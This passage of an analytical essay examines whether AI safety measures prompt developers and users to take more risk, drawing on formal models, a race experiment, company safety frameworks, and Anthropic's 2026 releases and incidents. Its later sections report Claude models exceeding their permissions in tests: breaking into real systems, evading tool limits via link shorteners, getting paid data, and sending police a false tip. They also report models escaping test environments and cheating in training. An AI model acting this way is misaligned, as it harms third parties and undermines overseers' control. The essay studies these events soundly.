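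I find this exchange helpful because it turns a dispute about a formula into a factual question. How does what developers release compare with what they would release if they had no safety concerns? The answer could differ between companies and products. A company might release a coding assistant as fast as it can build one but keep back a model that helps people design pathogens.

A developer could also follow a rule that allows little risk compensation. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Outsiders can help by inventing techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or by persuading the developer to accept a greater loss. If the developer always gives up 10% of a system's usefulness, a better technique makes the system safer and the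 developer has no reason to offset any of the gain. The developer in Trammell's model has no such fixed limit and reconsiders its whole plan whenever the danger changes.

Real companies probably do both. Staff who can win only so many concessions from management will use them on whichever safeguards work best, which is like having a fixed budget. A chief executive deciding whether to launch a powerful new model is more likely to weigh the remaining danger against the gain, as in Trammell's model.

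### Misjudged safety

Developers respond to how safe they think a system is. The next table reuses the example in which S doubles from 2 to 4, with k = 1 and no limit on C, but now the developer may misjudge the improvement.

| What the developer believes S is | C it chooses | Actual chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (does not notice) | 1 | 78% |
| 3 (notices half) | 2 | 61% |
| 4 (judges correctly) | 3 | 47% |
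| 8 (exaggerates) | 7 | 17% |

Survival was 61% before the improvement, so a developer that notices half of the improvement offsets the benefit exactly. A developer that overestimates the improvement puts everyone in far more danger. This is an extreme form of Hedlund's visibility condition. Keeping improvements secret is rarely practical, though, because a developer usually has to know about a safeguard to use it.

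A consistently overconfident developer is in much more danger throughout, but safety work still moves the chance of survival in the same direction as before. If the developer always thinks S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k, and the chance of survival falls from 22% to 17% as S rises from 2 to 4.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, and they can change a developer's beliefs without making the model safer. Suppose S is 2 but the developer thinks it is 4. The developer chooses C = 3, which gives a 22% chance of survival. If an evaluation exposes the mistake, the developer cuts C to 1 and the chance of survival rises to 61%. This is the reverse of risk compensation, because the developer takes less risk after learning that the system is more dangerous than it thought.

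An accurate evaluation can also reassure developers and so increase risk. If S is 4 and the developer thinks it is 2, correcting the mistake lowers survival from 78% to 47%. Evaluations can therefore help avoid compensation only if developers are overconfident, as many AI safety researchers believe they are. A company may also fix the problem that a failed test reveals, and that fix could lead to compensation like any other safeguard.

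Trammell's critic added that much technical safety research works partly like an evaluation, because it helps people agree about how large the risks are. Agreement matters when several companies could each cause a catastrophe, since the company that thinks the risk is lowest is the most likely to go ahead. Research that corrected that company's view could reduce risk even if it made the others slightly bolder.

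Safety measures can also mislead the people trying to restrain a developer. Redwood Research warns that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may adopt whatever measures satisfy them most easily. If it then faces less pressure to hold back, a measure with little direct effect could increase the danger even though the developer was not misled.

### States racing for a decisive advantage

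A developer without rivals can choose how much risk to run, but one with a rival must also consider what happens if the rival develops the technology first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a technology such as AI for a decisive military or political advantage.

Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy the technology at any level up to its own. Deploying at its own level gives it a better chance of winning than deploying one level below, but also a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At level 3 a state understands the technology fully and can use it without risk, so both states have a reason to wait.

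Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and minus its enmity if it loses. Enmity is Stafford and colleagues' term for how bad losing is, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples enmity is 0.3, so losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The table shows how they behave as safety research lowers the risk of deploying at the limit. The last column follows from that example's settings.

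| Risk of disaster when deploying at the limit | What the states do before either reaches level 3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | Both wait, but deploy a safer version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a safer version; both deploy at the limit if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy at the limit | 17% |
| 6% | Both always deploy at the limit | 6% |

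Cutting the risk of a single deployment from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall risk, because the states stop waiting. Once they always deploy the riskiest version they can, further safety research lowers the overall risk, but even a cut to 6% leaves it higher than it was at 22%.

The sudden jumps come partly from giving the states only a few options. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour in which neither would gain by changing its plan. Real rivals might not, and if they were already deploying recklessly at 22%, safety research would help from the start.

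In this model, safety research is more likely to help bitter enemies than mild rivals. Bitter enemies see losing the race as nearly as bad as a disaster, so they deploy even very dangerous technology, and safety research can do little to make them less cautious. But greater enmity never makes the race safer overall, and Stafford and colleagues recommend reducing it where possible.

They also suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rival powers until those results greatly reduce the risk, or should work on making a less powerful version of a technology safe enough that states choose it over the more powerful one. They do not argue that sharing safety research is generally harmful. The first suggestion would be hard to follow because researchers would need to know how close each state was to deploying. If the states were about to deploy anyway, waiting would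 be a mistake.

### Companies trading safety for performance

A related working paper by Trager, Dafoe and three others models developers that trade safety against performance. The group Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and tell every company and government about it. Yet a few years later, the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

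Each company chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A safety discovery shifts the curve, so a company could keep the same performance and be safer, or use some of the gain to improve performance and beat its rivals. If its rivals do the latter, it has more reason to do the same, and competition can leave the companies no safer than before.

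Companies stop trading safety gains for performance when better performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Those that care little about safety may already be at that point, so safety research should help most where companies are most reckless. Among companies that are limiting performance for the sake of safety, a small discovery may not reduce risk at all, and only a large one is sure to.

Modeling Cooperation thinks competition can cancel the benefit of a safety discovery but is highly unlikely to make companies less safe than before. In its model, that happens only if the discovery works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Trammell, by contrast, expects safety work to backfire whenever developers value life without the system and are far below their limit. His standard example also assumes safety work helps at every level of capability. Many real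 safeguards probably don't, so I would treat complete or excessive compensation as a possibility to check for, not the default.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much smaller offset. In Gan's model, three companies race from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. At the start they spend 50% and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

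In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63% if companies kept developing AI at the original speed. But the companies raise the share of their computing power they use for capability research to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

The offset is partial largely because the companies all stop at the same level of capability and can choose only how fast to get there, which leaves them little room to respond. Going from 50% of their computing power to the maximum of 95% shortens the race from 18 months to just under 15. The developer in Trammell's model can keep building more powerful systems, so it has far more to gain from each improvement in safety.

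Gan's percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts, but they show that competition does not necessarily produce a large offset. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so companies could offset part of any benefit by racing faster. A rule that limited every company's speed would prevent this.

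The kind of safety improvement also matters in races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a rising safety threshold. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back if it is high. Making it less dangerous to exceed the threshold could therefore start a race. Raising the threshold faster, by contrast, makes holding back easier to sustain, presumably because firms that wait can soon advance safely.

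Competition can increase danger without any risk compensation. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms spend more on speed and less on safety when the same resources are divided among more of them. Nobody has made the technology safer, so the firms have no reduction in risk to compensate for. To find risk compensation, we would need to hold competition fixed and change how dangerous the technology is.

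### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an AI race experiment with 338 people recruited online. Each player acted as a company developing a technology and competed against one other player. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

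The player who got furthest won a prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Players chose Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%, whereas strong compensation for safety would have led them to choose it more often at 60%. Their general willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions of both effects in advance but found neither. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which was added later, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis included the course of the race.

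The other player's choices mattered more. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. This fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that a state which is behind but still able to win may cut corners to catch up.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions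 had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

The experiment therefore provides some evidence that rivalry matters more than the level of danger, and no clear evidence of compensation. But the game was very different from AI development, since players could lose only what they had earned in it and their setbacks harmed nobody else. Each player also faced only one level of danger, so the experiment did not test how people respond when something they are already doing becomes safer.

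### When only cautious developers adopt safeguards

Safety research could also make AI more dangerous without leading any developer to take more risk. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that cautious companies will adopt new safeguards that slow them down, and reckless ones will not. The reckless companies would then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to develop the next ones faster.

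Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first very powerful system. The cautious company would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, and the reckless one a 20% chance, so the overall risk is 12.5%. A new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 2.5% but slows the company down. If the cautious company's chance of being first falls to 30%, the overall risk rises to nearly 15%. The safeguard reduces the overall risk only if the cautious company keeps at least a 43% chance of being first.

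This is uneven adoption rather than risk compensation. The cautious company has become safer without using the gain to take more risk, and the reckless company has not changed. Total risk rises because the reckless company is now more likely to lead, much as the Australian condom figures could change simply because the mix of men changed.

Uneven adoption and risk compensation need different solutions. Under uneven adoption, less burdensome safeguards are clearly good, since they slow cautious companies less and reckless ones may be willing to use them. Requiring every company to adopt the same safeguards would also help, and the post recommends much more spending on policy and advocacy for this reason. Under risk compensation, even a less burdensome safeguard that every company uses can lead them all to release more dangerous systems, so a limit on capability or deployment may also be necessary.

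The argument for uneven adoption assumes that safeguards burden companies enough to change who leads, which the post describes as possibly its weakest premise. Safer companies might attract business customers who worry about data leaks, or avoid failures that would set them back. Even the most reckless companies might adopt some of the research.

Caution by one company can also reduce the pressure on its rivals. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slow down together, it falls to 6%. The companies in the model all care equally about safety, though, so the result does not rule out a reckless rival speeding up.

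*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers divide computing power between safety and performance. Giving one developer cheaper computing power usually makes the race safer if that developer is much more cautious than its rivals, but often makes it more dangerous if the developer is only slightly more cautious. A very large subsidy makes the race safer because it puts one developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety.

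We could tell risk compensation from uneven adoption by following individual companies. Risk compensation occurs when a company adopts a safeguard and then releases a system it would otherwise have kept back. With uneven adoption, the company that adopts the safeguard releases less and loses ground to a rival that ignored it. Both could happen in the same industry at once, and we could not distinguish them by counting dangerous releases across all companies.

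## What AI companies and users have done as safeguards improved

Most of the public evidence on how AI companies respond to better safeguards comes from the companies themselves. They publish the rules they follow before releasing a model, and they usually explain the timing of the release. This evidence shows that safeguards influence releases, but outsiders can't use it to calculate an offset share because they don't know what a company would have released if the safeguards had not worked.

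### Rules that tie release to safeguards

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a published policy on which precautions a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or hacking needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

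Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because its rivals had not matched it, but continued to make individual releases conditional on safeguards.

Better safeguards therefore allow more deployment by design. Suppose a company will release any model whose expected harm is no more than 10 units. Its current model would cause 40 units without safeguards, so it needs safeguards that remove 75% of the harm. The next model would cause 100, so the company waits until its safeguards remove 90%. It releases both models with an expected harm of 10, having used the better safeguards to release a more capable model rather than to reduce expected harm. If it had kept the first model and added the better safeguards, the expected harm would have fallen to 4.

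A company's written risk limit works much like the target in Wilde's thermostat, except that Wilde's target is psychological. The comparison holds only when the limit is what stops the company from taking more risk. The limit also applies to each model separately, so ten models at the limit carry ten times the expected harm of one.

Releasing a model once it has adequate safeguards is the intended use of the added safety, as it was when vaccinated people went back to seeing their grandchildren. That stops being true if expected harm, including harm to people who never use the model, ends up at least as high as it would have been without the safeguards. A company could follow its framework exactly and still cause that much harm by misjudging its safeguards. If it believes they stop 99% of attacks and they actually stop 80%, the remaining harm is twenty times what it approved.

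The companies mostly set these limits themselves. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and thought that society, not engineers, should decide what risk to accept. They argue that AI companies have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering, changed what they mean, and used them to hasten military adoption of AI with lower safety standards. If so, deployment would rise with little or no direct safety benefit to offset the added risk. But their argument is about language and institutions, and they don't measure how much adoption the safety claims caused.

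### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users, provided it first developed safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

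On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, for general use. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

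The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user can see the switch. The same switch happens when someone tries to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, users got essentially all of Fable's abilities.

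Anthropic's tests give some idea of the safeguards' direct effect. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to get around the classifiers. In an outside partner's test, it complied with none of the harmful single requests, even when the testers tried 30 publicly known tricks. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing, and Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

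The classifiers seem to stop nearly all casual misuse, but it is much less certain how well they stop a patient expert. The difference matters because general release gives so many more people access to the model. If a thousand times as many people try to misuse it, the classifiers have to stop 99.9% of attempts to keep the number of successes from rising. Even 99.9% is too low, since vetted defenders presumably make very few malicious requests to begin with.

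The classifiers also don't protect against some harms, just as PrEP doesn't protect against syphilis. They screen users' requests and were not designed to stop the model from causing harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic judged that Fable's tendency to misbehave was low and about the same as Opus 4.8's. But if the rate of misbehaviour stays constant, more use means more incidents, and a more capable model may do more damage in each one.

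A company can also overstate its safeguards by accident. On 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the danger that Mythos Preview might act against its developers' wishes. Three days later, the company corrected the report to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

### Did the safeguards cause the release?

The official account is that better safeguards led to wider release. Several other things changed between April and June, or may have.

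Cost may have been another reason, besides safety, that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April. Fable was less than half the price, which suggests that it was cheaper to run. Even with Fable, Anthropic expected very high demand and planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more computing capacity. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it gave up little by restricting access.

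Competition is another explanation. A company that expects a rival to release a similar model soon has reason to hurry, whatever the state of its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, and that it accepted overly broad safeguards to do so. That statement is consistent with either caution or competitive pressure. The Glasswing partners also had two months to find and repair flaws, which would have made a public release somewhat less dangerous even without classifiers. Some observers suspected that the emphasis on danger was partly marketing, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

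The best evidence for the official account is that on the same day, Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed, and offered it only to vetted partners. Rivals, running costs and the state of the world's software were the same for both versions, so they can't explain why only Fable 5 was released to everyone. The comparison resembles the one between trims of a car model in Texas, and it strongly suggests that the safeguards mattered.

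However, it can't show how long Anthropic would have waited if the classifiers had failed. Once the protected version was on sale, holding back the unprotected one cost Anthropic little revenue, since most customers have no use for hacking tools. Holding back both would have cost it nearly all the revenue from its best model, and the company might not have done that for long.

On 12 June, after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone until 1 July. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* quotes the company objecting that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The company added that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases. That is probably true, and it means that companies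 release models knowing that some attacks will get through.

In the formal models, developers compensate for a safeguard only if they had been holding back, which few AI companies seemed to be doing in 2024. By 2026, at least one company was withholding its strongest model from most of its customers and had said which safeguards it would need before releasing the model more widely. A safeguard can then lead to a riskier release, though it may not have done so in this case.

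### An older dispute over human feedback

AI safety researchers had argued about a similar case three years earlier, that of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Some of its inventors worked on it as a step towards making AI do what humans want. It became one of the techniques behind ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a rush of investment.

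Paul Christiano, one of those inventors, defended the work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He accepted that it had probably sped up commercial AI, but thought the effect was modest, because companies could soon have made useful chatbots anyway by training models on examples of good answers. He also argued that holding the technique back would have hidden what the models could already do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought the simpler method would have worked considerably worse, and that ChatGPT had done a great deal to start a race.

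They disagreed about a counterfactual, and no later evidence has settled it. But training with human feedback is a poor example of risk compensation, because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. In OpenAI's own tests in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted to use it. Fable's classifiers are a better example, because they make the product slightly worse for honest customers and their main commercial value is that they allow it to be released.

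### When the danger looked greater than before

If companies deploy more when they feel safer, we would expect them to pull back when they find they were less safe than they thought. Anthropic did so twice in 2026.

On 30 July it reported that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and an outside firm had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Five days later the AI Security Institute reported something similar from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, which was its normal practice then but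 no longer is.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly pausing its own, and stopping some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed.

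In this sequence, bad news led to less exposure, and a new safeguard then led to more exposure. Nearly everyone would call it sensible to increase exposure after adding a safeguard, and it is also what risk compensation predicts. Whether the new classifier and the added exposure together raised or lowered risk depends on how good the classifier is.

Risk compensation may have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. People who believe that a model cannot escape the test environment may monitor it less closely and put fewer limits on what it can do. But the testers had a separate reason for switching off the safeguards, and nobody has shown that they would have been more careful if they had trusted the test environment less.

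The second retreat came in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting data that required a fee or an access token, using link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their tools, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In one incident, on 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

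Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

This is a large response to incidents that Anthropic said had minimal impact and were less severe than those of July. The company may have reasoned that a more capable model could do much worse in the same situation. It had also just had to brief the White House and notify the agencies involved, so embarrassment could explain some of the haste. The suspension covered tests, where losing web access reduces accuracy somewhat but does not reduce sales. Anthropic's customers' agents kept their web access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized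 actions* (2026) noted that over the summer both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

Safeguards and exposure can also grow together without one causing the other. Since its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, Anthropic had been improving its tools for catching models that learn to cheat in training, but by spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. A company trying to build stronger models would have wanted more training tasks anyway, so the rise in unchecked risk alongside better checking need not be risk compensation.

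### What users let agents do

Users of AI agents decide how much the agents may do without asking. A coding agent normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user can approve each request or tell it to stop asking.

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it is unclear whether that is less safe.

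These figures concern experience rather than safeguards. Selection may also skew them, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

Sandboxes bear more directly on risk compensation. A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and network connections so that it can work within those limits without asking permission. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The feature is meant to reduce human checking, and this may remove little protection, since the company later reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. If that rate held with a sandbox, users would see only 16 of every 100 requests they once saw and refuse about one, where before they refused seven. The change does harm if any of the other six were dangerous in a way that the sandbox does not contain.

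A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files elsewhere on the computer, but it can't stop the agent from writing bad code in its working folder. Drivers with early adaptive cruise control braked late for hazards that the system could not detect, and a programmer who stops reading an agent's code because the agent runs in a sandbox would make the same mistake. We don't know how often programmers do this.

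The evidence on people who use chatbots at work is mostly about trust. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, and those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. This is consistent with risk compensation, but it would also appear if people check less on tasks that the AI does well. The survey also did not measure what happens when a tool becomes safer.

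Users can't compensate for a safeguard they don't know about, but companies will find it hard to keep one hidden. Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on using it to develop advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch that Anthropic had apologised and made the restriction visible in response to strong complaints from users.

### The missing release date

The offset share for Fable 5 depends on when Anthropic would have released such a model without the classifiers. This calculation covers the 24 months from June 2026 and assumes that general access without classifiers does one unit of harm a month and restricted access does none. If Anthropic would have waited *T* months and then released the model unprotected, the classifiers lengthened general use from 24 − *T* months to 24. The table gives the offset share for classifiers that stop 90% or 50% of the harm.

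| Wait without classifiers | Offset share, 90% stopped | Offset share, 50% stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 2% | 14% |
| 6 months | 4% | 33% |
| 12 months | 11% | 100% |
| 18 months | 33% | 300% |

If competition would have forced an unprotected release by the autumn, the classifiers were almost entirely beneficial. If Anthropic would have waited the whole two years, general access would have caused no harm during that time, and the classifiers could only add harm by allowing an earlier release. The company's statements are consistent with both possibilities. Its willingness to keep Mythos 5 restricted suggests it would have waited a long time, though the revenue at stake suggests it would have released sooner.

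Before testing a new safeguard, a company could write down what it will release, to whom and when, if the safeguard fails, and file this plan with an outside auditor. It could also keep a dated list of models that were ready but held back, with the reason for each. Researchers could combine these records with counts of successful misuse per million sessions to estimate, at least roughly, both the safeguard's direct effect and the company's response to it. Comparing companies that adopted a safeguard at different times could also help, as it did with seat belt laws, if the technique became public on a known date and some companies already had an equivalent. But with so few companies, the margins of error would be wide.

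Users are easier to study than companies, because there are millions of them and a company can randomly assign which ones get a safeguard first. It could give half of its new customers a sandbox a few weeks before the rest, and tell only some of that half about it. Both halves would start with the same permission settings. The company could then compare how much freedom each group gave the agent and how many planted mistakes each group caught in the agent's work.
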